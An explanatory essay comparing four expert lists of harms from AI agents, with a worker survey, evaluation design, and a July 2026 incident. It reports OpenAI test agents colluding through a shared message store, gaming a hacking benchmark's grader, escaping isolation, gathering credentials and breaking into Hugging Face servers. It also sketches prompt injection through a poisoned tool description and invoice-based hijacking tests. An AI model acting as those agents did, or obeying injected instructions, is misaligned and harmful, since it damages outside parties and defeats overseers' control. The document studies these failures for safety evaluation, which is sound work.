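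Shao and colleagues interpret the ratings as how much involvement workers want. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a matter of fact. An editor who chose level 5 may have been defending the job, or may have known that the work includes calming an upset author, which an AI researcher could easily overlook. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the editor is right about the work, the experts have underestimated how often an agent working alone will fail.

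Workers' three main concerns leave out attackers, agents that fail together and the political power of AI companies, partly because the interview was about their own work. Workers may also have known little about what agents could do, a limitation Shao and colleagues acknowledge. Agents were much less capable in early 2025 than they are now, so a lack of trust in their accuracy might no longer be workers' top concern.

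The survey's sample also has gaps. It covers only 104 of the 287 occupations that the researchers identified as suitable, and people who look for paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with technology than most. The survey left out physical work. Respondents answered questions about tasks they did themselves, so the survey offers little evidence about the tenant, patient or job applicant who has to deal with someone else's agent. The US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and a Stanford research centre funded the work, so it was at least not an AI company's own account of what workers want.

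People who have used agents have still other complaints, such as those about wasted time and computing power in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied. This suggests that researchers should talk to people both before they start using agents and after months of use. Someone who has never relied on an agent can say what they would be upset to lose, but may not guess that the agent will spend all night repeating the same mistake.

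Consultation doesn't give people control over the result. The Stanford researchers chose the tasks and scales, and the workers couldn't add an entry to an expert list or stop an employer from buying an agent. Talking to Hendrix, Vallor warned against giving people "a voice, but not a say" and said the public needs a share in decisions about AI.

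## Which harms the lists name and which they leave out

Experts missed some harms that workers and users raised, and some that other experts had listed. Four groups chose their own categories: Chan and colleagues at universities, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, Gabriel and colleagues (mostly at Google), and Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft. Microsoft extended its list in 2026.

### Twelve harms compared

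In the table below, a harm is a category if the authors gave it an entry or heading, or proposed a safeguard mainly to prevent it. The safeguard criterion is included because Shavit and colleagues organised their paper by safeguard. A harm is a mention if it comes up only in an example, as an effect of something else, or in a discussion of another subject. Otherwise it is absent. Where it was unclear whether a harm was a mention or absent, it counts as a mention. One entry can count towards several rows.

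Misuse here means people using their own agent to harm others. If an attacker takes over someone else's agent, that counts as hijacking. Job loss means people losing work because agents do it instead.

| Harm | Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Bryan and colleagues, 2025, with the 2026 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a task | Mention | Category | Category | Category |
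| Hijacking by outsiders | Absent | Mention | Category | Category |
| Misuse by the user | Mention | Category | Category | Mention |
| Pursuit of unintended goals | Category | Category | Category | Category |
| Manipulation and dependence | Mention | Mention | Category | Category |
| Privacy | Mention | Mention | Category | Mention |
| Job loss | Absent | Category | Category | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Category | Mention | Mention | Mention |
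| Environmental cost | Mention | Absent | Category | Absent |
| Failures across many agents | Mention | Category | Category | Category |
| Loss of human skill | Mention | Mention | Mention | Category |
| Harm to people who never chose to use the agent | Category | Category | Category | Mention |

Some of these marks are debatable. Bryan and colleagues describe several ways an agent can expose confidential records, including staff files, but their entries concern faulty permissions, poor isolation and lost data labels. They treat harm to the person whose file leaks only as a consequence of these faults, so privacy is marked as a mention. The closest they come to concentration of power is a warning that a firm may become locked in to one supplier. Chan and colleagues are marked as mentioning privacy and environmental damage because of a single sentence about earlier research.

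The pursuit of unintended goals is the only category in all four lists, though its name varies. In the academic paper it is reward hacking, for example, and in Microsoft's list it is an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety.

Privacy, concentration of power, environmental harm and loss of human skill are each a category in only one list. Gabriel and colleagues have a category for ten of the twelve harms. The other two are concentration of power, which is a category in the academic paper, and loss of skill, which is one in Microsoft's list. OpenAI's paper adds nothing to this coverage, partly because of which harms were chosen as rows in the table. For example, the paper discusses companies that rush to adopt agents because their competitors have, but the table has no row for that. The number of categories is therefore a poor measure of quality, especially when one of the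 works has 20 chapters.

The lists cover the harms agents cause by going wrong better than those they can cause by working well, such as job loss, environmental cost and concentration of power. These three harms account for four of the five absences, and only 4 of their 12 cells are categories, compared with 21 of 36 for the other nine harms.

Hijacking is absent from the academic paper, mentioned in OpenAI's, and a category in the two later lists. Microsoft's seven additions don't change any marks in the table.

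### Three reasons for a gap

When a list leaves out a harm, the right response depends on why. The authors may have openly excluded it, their method may have been unable to find it, or the technology that causes it may not have existed yet.

Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes from their list. Earlier writers had cited bugs, including faulty assumptions and poor performance, as one reason people don't fully control software. Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from bugs and aim to show the harms that agency itself can cause. Suppose the joiner's assistant misreads £1,250 as £125 and the timber supplier stops delivering. Chan and colleagues' list has no heading for this, but Microsoft's does, with separate entries for misinterpreted instructions and hallucinations. People may forget the exclusion because Chan and colleagues explain it in their introduction, long before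 the categories, and a checklist copied from the headings alone won't include it.

Bryan and colleagues also openly exclude failures that agents inherit unchanged from the models inside them. If the joiner's assistant insults a customer in a letter, as any chatbot might, the failure is outside their list. But repeating prejudices it absorbed from the joiner over months of correspondence counts as bias amplification, because the agent's memory has made the problem worse.

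Job loss is missing from the same list for a different reason. A failure analysis records only mistakes, and an agent can cause job loss without making any. For example, if the joiner's assistant never made a mistake, the joiner would no longer need a bookkeeper.

Bryan and colleagues came very close to covering job loss. In their example of organisational knowledge loss, somebody presumably kept the firm's financial records before the agent did. They describe what the firm loses but not what happened to that person, and none of their eight effects is a loss of income. The only worker who loses a job in their examples is an employee whom an agent dismisses without permission. They don't mention job loss among the limitations of their analysis, so the omission is more likely a result of their method than a deliberate choice, although a security team may also have thought employment was outside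 its subject. Repeating the same analysis would probably not fill the gap; someone would need to start with the people around the system instead.

The clearest case of missing technology is what Microsoft calls agentic supply chain compromise. Agents learn what a tool does by reading a description of it in ordinary language. Suppose the joiner adds a tool that converts foreign invoices into pounds, and its description ends with an instruction to send a copy of every invoice to a certain address. The assistant reads the description and follows that instruction. A virus scanner finds nothing because the tool's code isn't malicious.

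Microsoft says this kind of attack was impossible until agents began reading tool descriptions from outside catalogues. In the closest example in its 2025 list, an attacker changes a tool's code so that documents go to the wrong place. It would be unreasonable to fault a list from early 2023 for leaving out the newer version. The remedy is to revise lists regularly, as Microsoft did.

The academic paper by Chan and colleagues leaves out hijacking, and its method explains this gap at least as well as its date does. They started from research on fairness and accountability, which covers discrimination and power more often than attackers. The date seems relevant because few agents were reading strangers' emails in early 2023. But the paper mentions ChatGPT plug-ins that could connect to Gmail and a web browser, so the technology was arriving as they prepared the paper for its conference.

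### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026 can show how these categories work in practice. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote the second account.

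OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In this benchmark, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately on isolated computers without internet access.

Some of the benchmark's 898 tasks were impossible, which its makers had not intended, and 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used it this way and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another parts of the work and looked for ways to cheat that would help them all. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though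 some noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They had also taken control of part of a customer's application on Modal, another company's cloud service. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time what its agents were doing to Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents four days later.

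The two accounts differ a little on the motive. OpenAI says that one main motive was to look up solutions online, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Both describe cheating rather than malice. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Most of the agents had no need to cheat, because they already had the right flag and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found it. They believed that a grader would reject the flag unless they had found it in the intended way.

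METR acknowledges several limits to its work. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore best read as good estimates.

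### Where each list would put the break-in

All four lists have a place for the break-in, but each leaves out an important part of it.

| List | Closest entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Reward hacking; instrumental goals | Agents that form a group; immediate damage to another company |
| Shavit and colleagues | Limits on actions; automatic monitoring; interruptibility | A group that can do what no single agent could; a case in which one company has every role |
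| Gabriel and colleagues | Goal failures; assistants that act against society's interests | Agents that cooperate too well |
| Bryan and colleagues, with the 2026 additions | Insufficient isolation; putting an objective ahead of safety; inter-agent trust escalation | Agents that attack outsiders with no human attacker behind them |

Chan and colleagues would call this cheating reward hacking. OpenAI also calls it that, and illustrates the idea with the same boat-racing game that Chan and colleagues had used three years earlier. The agents also collected passwords and access for later use, which fits Chan and colleagues' account of instrumental goals. But their paper lists both ideas under "harms yet to be identified" and doesn't identify a particular victim. A security manager at Hugging Face would have learned from it that agents may cheat, but not that they might break into an unrelated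 company to do so.

OpenAI's 2023 paper comes closest to predicting what happened. Shavit and colleagues warned that existing methods of isolation might not contain highly capable agents. They said isolation mattered especially during development, when nobody is sure what a system can do, and asked how to test such a barrier without risking the agent breaking through it. They also wanted monitors to watch for agents that store information online to retrieve in a later session. OpenAI found that the unauthorised communication often began in much the same way, when one agent left a note for itself and others came across it.

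These warnings were mostly open questions, and publishing them did not prevent the break-in. The paper's approach to accountability also fits the case badly because it relies on a developer, a deployer and a user who might each catch what the others miss, and OpenAI was all three.

Gabriel and colleagues would file the break-in under goal failures and under assistants that act against society's interests. Their chapter on cooperation is less helpful, although the break-in depended on cooperation, because they worried mainly about assistants that serve their own users so faithfully that everyone ends up worse off. At OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and better cooperation would have made the damage worse. Gabriel and colleagues also assume in their definition that an assistant acts for a user in line with that user's expectations, which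 hardly describes a research model under test.

Several entries on Microsoft's list at least partly fit the July events. Insufficient isolation covers an agent that reaches systems outside its intended scope. The example of an agent that produces a harmful compound while people are in the laboratory resembles the single-minded pursuit of a score. Inter-agent trust escalation, added in 2026, partly matches OpenAI's finding that agents adopted goals from one another without enough suspicion. But most of Microsoft's security entries describe a "threat actor", meaning a person or group who attacks the agent, whereas in July the agents were the attackers. The closest match is "impact outside intended environment", one of the eight effects.

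All of the lists can accommodate this event, but that does not mean they are nearly complete. Broad headings fit almost anything, and finding the right entry after an event is easier than using it to anticipate the event.

Even a precise match between an event and a list would be weak evidence of which kind of list it is. Suppose one kind covers eight of the twelve harms in the first table, another covers eleven, and an event is equally likely to involve any of the twelve. The event will then fit the shorter kind 8 times in 12 and the longer kind 11 times in 12. If a reader starts out thinking a list is equally likely to be either kind, one match raises the chance that it is the longer kind from 50% to 11 ÷ (8 + 11), or about 58%.

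Some of the twelve harms are more likely than others to produce an event that someone can investigate. A break-in has a date, a victim and a record of what the software did. A list that leaves out job loss could pass this kind of check for years, because the disappearance of bookkeeping jobs has none of these. The hundreds of incidents that Wang and colleagues collected are a better test than any single incident, but they are also biased towards harms that people notice and report.

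### What one test run can show

Evaluators face a similar problem because some harms appear within minutes and others only after years. The next table sorts the twelve harms by the minimum an evaluator would need to observe them.

| What the evaluator needs | Harms |
|---|---|
| One run of one agent | Mistakes, hijacking, obedience to a harmful request, pursuit of unintended goals, a leak of private data |
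| One run with many agents | Failures across many agents |
| Many users over weeks or months | Manipulation and dependence |
| Data on firms or whole societies over years | Job loss, loss of human skill, concentration of power |
| A mixture | Environmental cost, harm to people who never chose to use the agent |

A test in the top row is quick to set up. The evaluator sends the joiner's assistant an invoice with hidden instructions and sees where the money goes. If the assistant pays the thief, the evaluator knows that hijacking is possible, but if it doesn't, the evaluator has learned very little. Chan and colleagues make the same point about small trials and simulations. To estimate how often the harm happens, the evaluator has to repeat the test many times with realistic invoices.

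Misuse is only partly visible in a single run. An evaluator can see whether an agent agrees to write a fraudulent letter, but not how many customers would ask for one.

The break-in shows why some tests need many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and about 1,200 used the message board. Someone who watched a single agent would probably have seen only that it failed at its task. Microsoft warns that testing the underlying model alone will not reveal some of the new failure modes it lists. In session context contamination, for instance, no single step looks wrong, so the evaluator has to examine the whole task.

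Measuring manipulation and dependence requires human participants. A tester can read a conversation and judge that the assistant is flattering the user, but not whether the user now relies on it. Loss of skill takes even longer to measure. A researcher would need to test the joiner's staff before and after the firm bought an assistant, and compare them with staff at similar firms that had not bought one, because people forget how to do things for many reasons.

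Environmental harm is unusual because the evaluator can measure part of it immediately: the electricity used by one run. The total harm depends on how many people use agents, how efficient the equipment is and how the electricity is generated. Gabriel and colleagues say agents could also change how much people engage in other energy-intensive activities, such as computer programming, but describe estimates of such effects as speculative. Harm to people who never chose to use the agent also varies in how easily it can be traced. Hugging Face could date the damage to its servers, but a tenant whose rent rises because many landlords use the same software may never learn the cause.

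The same authors accordingly give the companies that develop AI systems the main responsibility for testing what those systems can do, and the companies that turn them into products a special responsibility for testing how people use them. Public bodies may be better placed to study effects on the economy or the environment, because they have specialist knowledge that AI developers lack. This division is sensible, but it leaves the harms that take longest to appear to organisations that don't control the product and may not have the data to study them.

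### From a category to a score

Evaluators must turn an expert list's categories into tests before using the list. Gabriel and colleagues describe three steps: choosing a target, finding a way to measure it and deciding what result is acceptable.

To test for goal hijacking, one of Microsoft's 2026 additions, the evaluator might send the joiner's assistant 200 invoices, hide an instruction in half of them, and count how often the assistant changes a supplier's bank details. If it does so for three of those 100, someone must decide whether 3% is acceptable. The evaluator should also count how often the assistant refuses a genuine change of details, because an assistant that rejects every change would score perfectly on security but be no use to the firm. A published list can name the harm to test for, but it doesn't help with balancing the two kinds of error, which depends on how much each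 would cost the joiner.

Microsoft wants red teams to base tests on its list. It singles out four of the new categories for any agent that handles live data or deals with the outside world: visual attacks, session context contamination, capability disclosure and goal hijacking. Tests based on these categories will be realistic, but they will also reflect the interests of Microsoft's own red team. A company that used only this list to build its testing programme would have dozens of ways to check for attackers but no way to check for job loss or environmental harm.

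ExploitGym builds its tasks around weaknesses in software rather than a list of harms that agents might cause. It measures whether an agent can break into a program, and OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But a high score doesn't show whether a skilled agent would attack a company without being told to.

To succeed on the published benchmark, an agent must find the right flag and must do so through the intended weakness. OpenAI's version left out the second condition, which would have caught some cheating. As a result, an agent that broke into Hugging Face could have received the same mark for the same flag as one that stayed on its own computer.

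OpenAI learned what its agents had done from a security alert and from records of their actions and reasoning. It now plans to use much more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning while they work, and to isolate its test computers more strictly. Both measures resemble practices its staff recommended in 2023.
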